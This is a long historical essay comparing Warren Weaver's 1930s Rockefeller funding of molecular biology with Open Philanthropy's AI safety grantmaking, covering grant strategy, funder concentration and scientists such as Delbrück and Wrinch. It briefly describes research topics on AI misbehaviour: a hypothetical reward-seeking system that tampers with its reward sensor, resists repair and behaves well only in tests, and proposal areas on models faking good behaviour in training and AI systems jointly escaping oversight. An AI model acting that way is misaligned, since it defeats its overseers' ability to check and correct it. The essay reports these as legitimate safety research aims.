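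Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that he might be looking only at the successes, but argued that a list of prominent philanthropists interested in these issues, drawn up beforehand, would have been fairly short. A short list of donors doesn't show how many projects failed, because each donor may have backed many. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a later forum post, proposed a study to find out. It took the 90 per cent as the share of Open Philanthropy's grants that would have no impact, but Karnofsky had given it as a risk he would accept on a single grant and did not forecast an overall failure rate.

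The argument works best when the bets are independent. If twenty independent grants each had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, all of them would fail only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). AI safety grants are not independent, because if advanced AI turned out to be easy to control, most of the research on controlling it would prove unnecessary.

### What Karnofsky had doubted

In 2007, Karnofsky first came across the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he recalled being bothered that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that the experts had good reasons they were not bothering to explain.

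In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) set out his doubts about the institute, a small organisation that worked on AI safety. One objection, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that developers could build AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool works out what to do and tells a person, as a route planner does, whereas an agent also does it. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then the institute's director and later wrote Open Philanthropy's study of early field growth, read a draft. He generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

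Karnofsky also distrusted any project in which people couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust. He expected future AI methods to differ so much from existing ones that early safety work would be useless.

He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers. He saw how they received *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the experts had no hidden rebuttal. The problem mixed technical and social questions, it was not relevant to anything pressing, and no branch of computer science was responsible for it. Reading about the history of philanthropy also made him more hopeful about projects that rest mainly on reasoning.

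This inference was reasonable, but if no field had the relevant expertise, the silence of experts was no longer evidence against the idea, and nobody was well placed to tell Karnofsky if he was wrong.

### The case in 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy began with *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief report of the kind it called a "shallow investigation" and used to decide what to study further. The report suggested that a donor could pay for technical research, for work in law, economics and policy, and for education. It also noted that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks, to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy co-funded the resulting grant competition in 2015.

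In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. The concern was "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it was at least 1 per cent.

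Karnofsky then applied the three criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay with the same main title as the earlier report. He considered the cause important because people might misuse such a technology, or a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and cause a disaster. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, but the stakes were so high that even a small chance mattered a lot. He considered the cause neglected because only a few organisations worked on it, most of them connected to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). Few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research.

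Tractability had been his biggest reservation. He became less worried about it because a 20-year horizon made it more likely that current methods would still matter, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems were worth working on straight away. One such problem involved a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. If it became capable enough, it might interfere with the sensor that reports the reward and resist anyone who tried to repair it. It might still behave well in tests, where it had no opportunity to do this.

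He also argued that even if the early projects proved useless, they would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the problem, who might be needed later.

Karnofsky's team also looked for critics. It asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and got 25 conversations, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people in private labs. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and came away slightly more positive. This is weak evidence, because a few prominent researchers who were probably very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. His colleague Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI and similar issues when he joined, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO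 on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

The initial commitment was mostly of senior staff time, since Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make.

### From backing people to naming topics

Karnofsky did not trust his staff to pick the research. A panel of experts chose the winners of the 2015 competition, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its non-technical staff had needed to choose them. In 2016 he was working with several technical advisers to identify the most important problems. He worried that pushing particular lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers would make people take the whole subject less seriously.

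So the early aim was to enlarge the field, and fellowships were one proposed way to do it. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at the Future of Life Institute, admitted in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might not be the right strategy, but thought it at least gave the funder something to measure. Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have counted more people working on the problem as a success, whereas Weaver was not satisfied with grants that only increased the amount of research.

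Nine years later, Open Philanthropy was much more specific. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Staff drew up the list in consultation with technical advisers, marked eight areas as favourites, and warned that applications in three others would face a high bar.

| Group of topics | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
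| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether safeguards hold if AI systems work together to escape oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out what makes a model fake good behaviour during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to appear in tests |
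| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Finding new ways to align systems far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could cover anything from computing bills to a new academic lab or organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which they could submit even if they had barely thought about the subject. Proposals outside the 21 areas were eligible but had lower priority.

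Karnofsky's 2016 list of technical problems overlaps only partly with the 2025 list. Both include making models easier to understand and stopping them from gaming their rewards. But his list also included systems that learn human values by observing people and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, neither of which has its own heading in 2025. Much of the 2025 list concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which hardly figured in safety research in 2016. Karnofsky had worried that early work would go out of date, and he was partly right.

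The three high-bar areas were conceptual work on the risks, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and new model designs that would be easier to understand. These are among the most speculative areas on the list, so one might expect a hits-based funder to favour them. Open Philanthropy may have been cautious because good proposals in such areas are hard to tell from bad ones. It openly said that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking by importance.

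There seems to be no public list of the grants the request funded. One known recipient is Huan Sun, a computer scientist who won two grants, according to a university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities. If the organisation awarded the full $40 million as planned, that was about a quarter of the $157 million it spent on technical AI safety that year.

### The strategy in 2026

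The request did not fill all the gaps. In December 2025, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2025), wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would help, such as policy work in many neglected countries, had no significant project devoted to them. He attributed this mainly to a lack of promising applications.

Coefficient Giving has responded by trying to recruit applicants. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new AI safety organisations, and the programme includes talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Its *Build something important* lists ideas for these organisations, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it. Founders may propose other ideas, and Coefficient Giving says it wants them to bring their own convictions.

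Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, described the rest of the strategy in a September 2026 post. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its stronger grantees to plan for larger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. Among the research groups it already supported, Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. One of Coefficient Giving's teams plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others also allow for it taking longer.

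Grants also go out faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He wants to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff are hurrying partly because they expect a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire before they can use the money well.

### Weaver's choice and Karnofsky's

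No source compares how the two men chose, so this comparison is an inference from their records. Weaver started from a scientific opportunity, the new instruments of physics and chemistry, and preferred fields that had already had some success. AI safety would not have qualified in 2015, since it had few results, departments or secure jobs. It looked more like biophysics, the "orphan subject" that Weaver left to funders with more faith and patience.

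Karnofsky started from a danger and then asked whether anyone could do anything about it. He needed some sign that progress was possible before he would commit, but a modest one was enough because the stakes were so high. Starting from a danger limits what a funder can do when research goes badly. Weaver could let embryology stay small and give the money to biochemistry. A funder worried about a danger can change its methods, as the lists of 2016 and 2025 suggest, but it cannot reasonably switch to a danger that is easier to study.

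Karnofsky's organisation was also less concentrated than Weaver's division. Open Philanthropy practised what it called worldview diversification, putting substantial money behind the best causes according to each of several moral and practical outlooks. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. Over Weaver's whole tenure, about 82 per cent of his spending outside agriculture went to experimental biology. The difference is smaller within the chosen field. Open Philanthropy named 21 areas in its request and also funded training and organisations, while nearly half of Weaver's spending on experimental biology was basic support for biology as a whole.

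The two funders differed most in who could reject proposals. Weaver's president and trustees both cut his plans, and Fosdick put them before an outside panel led by the hostile Flexner. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, a grant investigator recommended each grant, and Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve it. Karnofsky described this process in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, and hoped eventually to leave most decisions on a cause to the person who knew it best.

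Coefficient Giving has moved far in that direction. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. By comparison, Weaver's entire division began with about $47 million a year in today's money.

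Open Philanthropy's early programme had critics and advisers, but Karnofsky chose whom to consult and decided what to make of their answers. Flexner's panel, by contrast, reported to a trustee who was openly worried about the Rockefeller programme. It is hard to say which arrangement works better. Fosdick got little from the panel, but Mason's cuts probably helped Weaver, who would not have made them himself.

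### One dominant funder

If one organisation supplies most of the money, its tastes can decide which ideas get a trial. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026 largely from public information, gives a rough idea of the scale. These are its figures for the larger funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
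| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 per cent of the total in 2025 and would account for about 56 per cent in 2026. These shares are approximate because many of the figures are guesses and some money that one funder gives to another appears twice. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would put its share that year at about 70 per cent. The table leaves out AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

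Some people in AI safety complain that groups that shaped the field's early thinking can no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy, and that applicants learn to avoid anything that might embarrass it or its main donors. They also say it has been too wary of blunt public warnings and of groups on the political right, and too ready to trust the AI companies. Much of this criticism is second-hand, and rejected applicants have an obvious reason to blame the funder's preferences. Some of these critics also credit Open Philanthropy with building the field.

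The complaint about public warnings has some merit. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that exaggerated media coverage would lead to premature regulation, and he thought regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. He was wary of paying people to talk about misuse, because they would have an incentive to attract attention. These views were defensible at the time, but an advocate who disagreed with them had few other places to go for money. His caution was also in tension with his essay on hits-based giving, published only weeks earlier, in which he refused to avoid controversial positions.

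A funder's tastes also affect what people propose. Open Philanthropy reported that its level of interest in a cause, including its willingness to pay, strongly influenced the opportunities it found. Fosdick had noticed the same thing at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1934.

Coefficient Giving's published statements are a partial reply. It invites ideas that are not on its lists, and Muehlhauser attributed the gaps to a shortage of good proposals. That is probably true of many gaps, but it does not settle the matter, since people seldom write proposals they expect a funder to reject. Karnofsky defended having few decision-makers in general by saying that he wanted individuals to pursue ideas that excited them, with the better ones gaining support over time. This works well if many such individuals have money, but much less well if they all work for the same organisation.

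Open Philanthropy's recent grants count against the harshest version of the criticism. One critic had tentatively guessed that Redwood Research could no longer get its funding, but Redwood is now among its largest AI safety grantees.

Other donors provide some relief. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, divides its decisions among several people. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes recommenders working in three tracks (main, freedom and fairness), with each organisation receiving the sum of the three tracks' recommendations. Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI development. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects that may well fail. The OpenAI Foundation is much larger than either, but it owns a big stake in a frontier lab, so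 it is not an obvious source of funding for critics of the labs.

Having more donors does not always mean that more people choose which projects to fund. Tuna told Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, across all causes, came from people other than her and Moskovitz. If those donors follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, its staff still choose the projects.

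### Gilliam's case for concentration

Eric Gilliam wants AI donors to largely concentrate their funding instead of spreading it widely. He wrote his May 2026 essay in FreakTakes after entering a competition run by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which asked how the OpenAI Foundation could turn possibly hundreds of billions of dollars into good results from AI. Gilliam's answer concerns scientific research in general and does not discuss AI safety as a field to fund.

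Gilliam thinks that spending money well is too complicated to work out from first principles, so a new funder should pick a successful predecessor and copy them. He chooses Weaver, whom he considers the best scientific philanthropist of all time. By his account, Weaver put most of his funding into one very young field for about two decades, although it produced few results in the early years. Gilliam believes this worked because the strands of research made one another more valuable. He thinks few foundations do the same because they lack courage and will not trust one person for that long.

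He suggests looking for new Weavers in areas that government panels and venture capitalists tend to neglect, such as new fields, scientific instruments, and discoveries that require laborious practical work. He thinks AI donors can afford several Weavers at once but cannot "diversify their way to Weaver". In a footnote he allows that $1 billion a year might be enough to diversify in cheaper subjects.

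Whether concentrating funding helps depends heavily on how much money a field needs to become important. Suppose a funder has $500 million and can choose among ten young fields, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming important if it gets enough money. If a field needs the whole $500 million, dividing the money achieves nothing, and backing one field gives a 10 per cent chance of success. If $50 million is enough, backing all ten gives a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Gilliam does not estimate how much a field needs.

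Weaver's accounts imply that experimental biology cost at most about $830 million over 27 years, at today's consumer prices. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. This supports Gilliam's view that AI donors could pay for several people like Weaver. But a foundation that funds several such people in different fields is diversified, even if each person's programme is not.

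The other condition is that someone can pick the right field. If Weaver could spot promising fields better than other people, it made sense to let him concentrate funding. As evidence that he could, Gilliam notes that Weaver also helped start the Green Revolution and saw the importance of computers early. That is stronger evidence than a single success, but Weaver's record also includes machine translation, and Gilliam is writing about him because his biggest bets succeeded. Another officer might have made an equally large and courageous bet on forestry or colloid chemistry in 1932, and nobody would now hold that officer up as a model.

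Gilliam also makes Weaver sound freer than he was. Mason and the trustees supervised him closely, and a funder that copies only the concentration and the trust would omit that oversight.

Following the advice in AI safety would have been risky in 2016. A funder that put four fifths of its budget into one of the technical problems on Karnofsky's list might have chosen interpretability, which is still a large part of the field. But it might instead have chosen systems that learn human values by watching people, and spent years on work that no longer had its own heading in 2025.

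## How physicists and chemists were drawn into biology

By the spring of 1933 Weaver had a field and a budget, but very few of the people he wanted were working in that field. Physicists, chemists and biologists belonged to separate academic communities. The few who worked across them had no group of their own, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's later account of the programme. Weaver had to find candidates one at a time and persuade each that they could break the most new ground in biology.

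### Finding the people

Weaver drew physicists and chemists into biology mostly by travelling. In the programme's first three years, he and three full-time officers made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries. If the four shared the work equally, each made about 44 visits a year, and travelling to Europe then meant crossing the Atlantic by ship.

The officers recorded their conversations in diaries. Weaver's are held at the Rockefeller Archive Center. His 1933 volume covers a trip to Europe from 3 May to 13 June and also describes the political situation in Germany, where Hitler had been in power for a few months. Over time the officers learned from these records who was doing what, so they could notice when a chemist in one city had a method that a physiologist in another needed.

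The foundation's officers already had contacts among physicists and chemists. The Rockefeller boards had funded both fields for more than a decade, and many scientists in Europe and North America had held Rockefeller fellowships. The officers kept in touch with these former fellows, and one of these contacts later mattered a great deal.

Weaver also had to learn whose opinion to trust in eight disciplines. According to Kohler, he first relied on committees of the National Research Council, an American scientific body that already selected Rockefeller-funded fellows. As he gained confidence, he began seeking out applicants and selecting projects himself. He considered asking the Council for six more committees, in fields such as nutrition and genetics, but wanted them only to survey their fields and suggest names.

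Much of Weaver's recruiting consisted of persuading famous scientists to use their equipment to study living things. The physicist Niels Bohr, the physiologist August Krogh and the chemist Theodor Svedberg all received some of his early grants, and all three had won Nobel Prizes before he took office. Rees praises Weaver for finding promising young scientists before other people recognised their quality, but this is true of only some of the people he funded.

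### Why the project grant won

Weaver originally meant to use four kinds of support together:

| Kind of support | What it paid for | Who was to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Recruiting and training a person | Committees of experts |
| Grant-in-aid | A small piece of research, at $100 to $1,000, often by a former fellow in a first job | The Foundation's officers |
| Institutional grant | Science at a university or department in general | The university's own research committee |
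| Project grant | A planned piece of research, at about $6,700 a year, usually for three years | The Foundation's officers |

Weaver had hoped to rely mainly on institutional grants, but the budget cuts of 1933–34 left him with project grants, which he had seen as a temporary compromise.

The grants averaged $6,700 (roughly $160,000 in today's money), which turned out to suit nearly everyone. The trustees disliked scattering money in small sums and were nervous about large ones, so they were comfortable with a moderate amount. Universities covered the overheads, so the Foundation's money went further. Weaver could judge each proposal against his programme, and he could often discreetly influence the plan before approving it. Some grants were much larger than the average, though, and the first five averaged $37,000.

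A typical project applied a physical technique to a biological problem, and the grant often paid for a physical scientist and a biologist to work together. One grant in Copenhagen supported Bohr, the chemist George de Hevesy and Krogh in using radioactive isotopes to study physiology. In such collaborations, the physicist did not have to retrain as a biologist, the biologist did not have to learn to make isotopes, and neither had to give up a job. This probably explains much of the grant's success as a recruiting tool, although Kohler puts more weight on the control it gave Weaver.

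Biochemistry and biophysics accounted for 16 of the 39 projects that Weaver had chosen by the end of 1934, including six of the eight in Europe. Most of the people with "biochemistry" grants were physical and organic chemists, physiologists, physicists, mathematicians and biologists, because Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work in the subject. Kohler counts only a few who were biochemists in the usual academic sense, among them Vincent du Vigneaud, Hans Clarke and Hans Krebs. The older leaders of American biochemistry were not among the grantees.

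Some of these outsiders moved much further from their original fields than others. A theoretical physicist who took up genetics made a bigger change than an organic chemist who took up vitamins. Kohler's list of disciplines suggests that small changes were common, and they were presumably easier to arrange.

Weaver never relied only on project grants. In November 1936 he told one of his officers that the lean years were ending and to look again for opportunities to make larger institutional grants, such as one the trustees were then considering for chemistry at Oxford.

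### Three instruments

In the early 1930s scientists did not know whether proteins were well-defined molecules, and many thought they were loose clumps of no fixed size. Svedberg, at Uppsala in Sweden, had built an ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins a solution fast enough to make protein molecules sink towards the outer edge. The molecules' weight can be calculated from how fast they sink and how fast they diffuse. If they sink together, leaving a sharp boundary behind them, they are all about the same size. Many proteins behaved like this, which was good evidence that they were definite molecules whose structure a chemist could hope to work out.

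Weaver understood the ultracentrifuge better than most of what he funded. In 1924 he and Mason published a mathematical paper on how small particles settle in a fluid, which turned out to contain the basic theory of the machine. The Foundation paid Svedberg to develop his ultracentrifuge for biochemistry, and later bought several of the first ones built in the United States.

The second technique came from Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University who discovered heavy hydrogen in 1931. Its atoms weigh about twice as much as ordinary hydrogen atoms but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so they are good labels for tracking food through an animal's body. In 1934 Weaver gave a grant to Urey and a group of Columbia biologists and biochemists for experiments with heavy water, which contains this hydrogen.

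Rudolf Schoenheimer, a biochemist who had left Germany in 1933, took up the method in Clarke's department at Columbia. He fed mice fat labelled with heavy hydrogen and found that much of it went into storage, even when the mice were not getting enough to eat. They were constantly burning older fat and replacing it. Biochemists had generally assumed that an animal burned the fat in its food and kept its stored fat in reserve. Ordinary chemical analysis could not have revealed the replacement, because without a label new fat looks exactly like old fat. Schoenheimer later found similar turnover in proteins.

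X-ray crystallography, the third technique, was physicists' work from the start. X-rays passing through regularly spaced atoms scatter most strongly at angles θ that satisfy nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the spacing between layers of atoms and n a whole number. Someone who knows the wavelength and measures the angle can calculate the spacing.

William Astbury, a physicist at Leeds, took X-ray photographs of wool, which gives a much blurrier pattern than a crystal of salt. He found that the pattern changed when he stretched the fibre and changed back when he let it go. The long protein molecules in wool must therefore be folded, and must unfold under tension. Astbury was wrong about the exact shape of the fold, but other people could use his photographs to look for a better one. Weaver was especially fond of his work.

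### Linus Pauling and haemoglobin

Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist who studied how atoms bond, first received Rockefeller money before Weaver arrived. In 1930, when the Foundation still funded physical science for its own sake, it gave him a grant for X-ray work in chemistry. Mason thought at the time that the method might eventually help biology too.

After 1933 the Foundation required projects to bear directly on its biology programme, so Pauling had a strong reason to find a biological molecule that interested him. He chose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It contains iron, and he already understood the bonds around metal atoms. In 1936 he and his colleague Charles Coryell found that a magnet attracts haemoglobin without oxygen but slightly repels haemoglobin that carries it, which showed that the iron's bonds change when oxygen attaches. In 1938 the Foundation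 gave him grants to study haemoglobin's structure, according to *Molecular biology*, an entry in a bibliography of medical history.

The order of events suggests that the money helped steer Pauling toward proteins, but doesn't prove it, since a chemist as curious as he was might have reached them without it. If it did steer him, he was what Simon Flexner had feared in 1934, a scientist tempted into a new subject by grants. The move worked out very well. Pauling had the skills for the new problem and became absorbed in it.

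### Max Delbrück's move

Max Delbrück moved further than Pauling, and he described the move at length in an interview for Caltech's archives, *Max Delbrück* (Harding 1979). Born in Berlin in 1906, he began in astronomy, but after a failed attempt at a thesis on exploding stars he switched to theoretical physics at Göttingen. He did not feel he was doing well at that either.

In 1931 Max Delbrück got a Rockefeller fellowship to work on physics in Copenhagen and Zurich. In Copenhagen he was influenced by Niels Bohr, who was trying to extend an idea from quantum mechanics to biology. In atomic physics, measuring one property of a particle can rule out measuring another. Bohr suspected that living things were similar, and that scientists could find out where an animal's molecules were or watch how the animal behaved, but perhaps not both. He argued this in a lecture in 1932. Biologists ignored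 it, and the biochemists who noticed it were dismissive, but Delbrück took it seriously enough to learn some biology. He turned down a job in Zurich with the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and became an assistant to Lise Meitner in Berlin, partly because her institute was near the biology institutes.

Meitner employed Delbrück as a physicist, but he did biology on the side in a private seminar that met mostly at his mother's house. In 1935 he wrote a paper with the geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky and the radiation specialist Karl Zimmer on how radiation causes mutations in fruit flies. The number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, whether the rays were weak or strong and whether the flies received the dose all at once or in instalments. This fitted the idea that a gene is a large, stable molecule that a single hit can alter. They published the paper in a Göttingen journal that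 hardly anyone read, and sent copies to people who might be interested.

By then his prospects in Germany were poor. To lecture at a university he had to attend a political indoctrination camp. He went to two, talked too freely, and did not get permission to teach.

Then an officer from the Foundation's Paris office came to see what former fellows were doing. Delbrück was reading a book by R. A. Fisher, a statistician and geneticist in London, so the officer suggested a fellowship there. Delbrück said he would rather go to Caltech, in Pasadena, which had a famous group of fly geneticists. The officer surprised him by agreeing straight away. The Foundation insisted that he have a job to go back to, and Meitner and her colleague Otto Hahn guaranteed him one.

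Max Delbrück reached Caltech in the autumn of 1937 and found that he couldn't understand the papers on fly genetics, which by then had their own terminology. He was away camping when Emory Ellis gave a seminar on bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria, so he went to see Ellis when he got back.

Ellis was a physical chemist with a fellowship for cancer research. He had read that viruses might play a part in cancer, and thought that the viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, might be the best ones to study. He had taught himself the methods with an autoclave, an oven and a few dozen pipettes, and had found his phages in Los Angeles sewage. When he spread the phages thinly over a plate covered with bacteria, each one and its descendants would make a hole in the bacteria about a millimetre wide by the next morning, so he could count the phages by counting the holes.

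Delbrück was overwhelmed to find that he could do simple experiments on something like the atoms of biology and have results overnight. One particle could produce some 200 more in half an hour, and understanding how it did so would explain a good deal about how genes copy themselves. He gave up his work on flies and joined Ellis.

The terms of the two men's fellowships made a difference. Ellis's sponsor decided after a year that phages were too far from cancer and made him return to tumours in mice. The Foundation renewed Delbrück's fellowship without difficulty, although he had abandoned the subject he came to study. A project grant for fly genetics would have been harder to redirect. Project grants, Weaver's favourite tool, were good at getting established scientists to try a new application, but the programme's best-known convert came through a fellowship, which backed the person and left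 him free to change subject.

The fellowship ran out in 1939, just after war broke out in Europe. Caltech did not offer Delbrück a post, and he lived for several months on money borrowed from friends. The Foundation then told him about a job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville and agreed to pay half his salary of $2,500, provided that half his time was free for research. Its share was about $29,000 a year in today's money.

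### The phage group

At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was working on phages in New York. They spent the following summer together at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island, and in 1943 published the experiment that made them well known. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) gives the details.

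When phages attack a culture of bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die, but a few survive and have resistant descendants. Either contact with the virus made those few resistant, or they had mutated before it arrived. It was hard to tell which, because the only way to find resistant bacteria was to add the virus.

Luria proposed growing many separate cultures from a few bacteria each and counting the resistant cells in every one. If contact caused resistance, each bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving. The counts would differ only by chance, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to the mean. If mutation during growth caused resistance, the count would depend on when the mutation happened. A bacterium that mutated one division before the end would leave 2 resistant cells, but one that mutated ten divisions before the end would leave 2¹⁰, or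 1,024. Most cultures would have few resistant cells, and an occasional one would have a huge number.

Luria wrote to Delbrück about this, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a full mathematical theory. The counts varied far more than chance allowed, so the bacteria had mutated beforehand. Many scientists had believed that bacteria inherited traits they acquired by adapting. The result was the first real evidence that bacteria have genes that mutate like those of higher organisms, and it meant that geneticists could use bacteria, which multiply much faster than flies.

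Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis, joined them in 1943. Since Delbrück and Luria were citizens of countries at war with the United States, Delbrück described the three as two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society".

The group grew partly because Delbrück imposed some order on it. Until 1944 most phage researchers used strains they had found themselves, so their results were hard to compare. Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, an agreement to concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria, according to the National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*.

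In 1945 Delbrück began teaching a summer phage course at Cold Spring Harbor. He recalled that it was Luria who saw that the field needed more people to get far. Applicants had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers, because phage researchers do such calculations all day. Delbrück had tried a similar course at Vanderbilt, where the undergraduates could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴.

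The course ran for 26 consecutive years and took well over 400 students, including biochemists and physicists. The eminent physicist Leo Szilard came in 1947. Of the about 130 people who attended the first ten courses, at least 30, or nearly a quarter, became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high share for a summer course, but many of them must have been leaning towards the field before they applied. Delbrück was modest about the numbers, and thought it was also useful to have scientists elsewhere who could understand phage papers.

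Delbrück also organised meetings, the first of which drew eight people to Nashville in 1947. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and continued every year until 1981, eventually with hundreds of participants. The Foundation had recruited one physicist, Delbrück, and he and a refugee biologist recruited the others. Nobody at the Foundation had planned this when its officer from Paris visited him in Berlin.

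Delbrück also brought a physicist's prejudices. He was impatient with biochemistry, which he thought would produce endless lists of reactions without explaining how a gene copies itself. He had a point about the biochemistry of the time, but he later admitted that he had been glib and arrogant and had not wanted to spend time learning any. The bacteriologist Oswald Avery and his colleagues, who were outside Delbrück's group, discovered that genes are made of DNA, and the discovery took Delbrück completely by surprise.

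Bohr's idea, which had brought him into biology, turned out to be wrong.

### Dorothy Wrinch and the cyclol theory

In May 1936, Weaver cited the work of Pauling, Astbury and the Copenhagen group as examples of research that his programme had redirected. He also named Dorothy Wrinch, a British mathematician whose theory of proteins became one of the programme's best-known failures.

In 1930, her husband's breakdown left Wrinch alone with a young daughter and very little income. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Forgetting Dorothy Wrinch* reports that an early attempt to get Rockefeller money failed because she applied for two grants in different subjects, which made her look unserious. She went to Vienna on other fellowships, became interested in mathematical biology and joined a circle of theoretical biologists around Cambridge. According to Agnes Scott College, the Foundation gave her a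 five-year fellowship in 1935 to apply mathematics to biological problems.

Most chemists thought of a protein as a chain of amino acids. Wrinch proposed that a rare type of bond, the cyclol bond, also linked the chain to itself sideways, forming a sheet of six-sided rings that could fold into a closed cage. Her theory predicted that symmetry allowed cages of only certain sizes, and in her main series they contained 72n² amino acids (72, 288, 648 and so on). This seemed to explain why Svedberg kept finding proteins of definite weights. It also matched some chemists' estimates that egg albumin, the main protein in egg white, contained about 288 amino acids.

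Pauling and the chemist Carl Niemann attacked Wrinch's cyclol theory in 1939. They argued that the X-ray evidence did not support it. They also calculated, from measurements of the heat released in chemical reactions, that a cyclol cage would be far less stable than an ordinary chain, so a protein built that way should fall apart into chains. Wrinch (1939) disputed their arguments in *The Geometrical Attack on Protein Structures*. The quarrel lasted about a decade and became bitter, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Wrinch, Dorothy (1894–1976)*. Proteins turned out to be folded chains, though chemists later found the cyclol bond in alkaloids of the fungus ergot.

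A chemist at Imperial College London has since argued that Wrinch was less wrong than her critics implied, and that she might have been right with a little more luck. He also points out that her cages were too rigid to work the way scientists now understand most enzymes to work.

The case shows how hard it was for Weaver to tell good outsiders from bad ones early on. Four years into the programme, his short list of its best results included both Pauling and Wrinch. They looked similar on paper, since both were applying an outside discipline to proteins with great confidence. Pauling made mistakes too, including his theory of how antibodies form.

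Delbrück is a more useful comparison for Wrinch. Both were theorists who came to biology with a beautiful idea that failed. But Delbrück worked with Ellis and then Luria, and he could see from plates of bacteria by the next morning if he was wrong. Wrinch had no laboratory and relied on other people's measurements, often of substances too complicated to test her theory conclusively. She also lacked a secure post, which probably made it harder to give up the theory that had made her famous.

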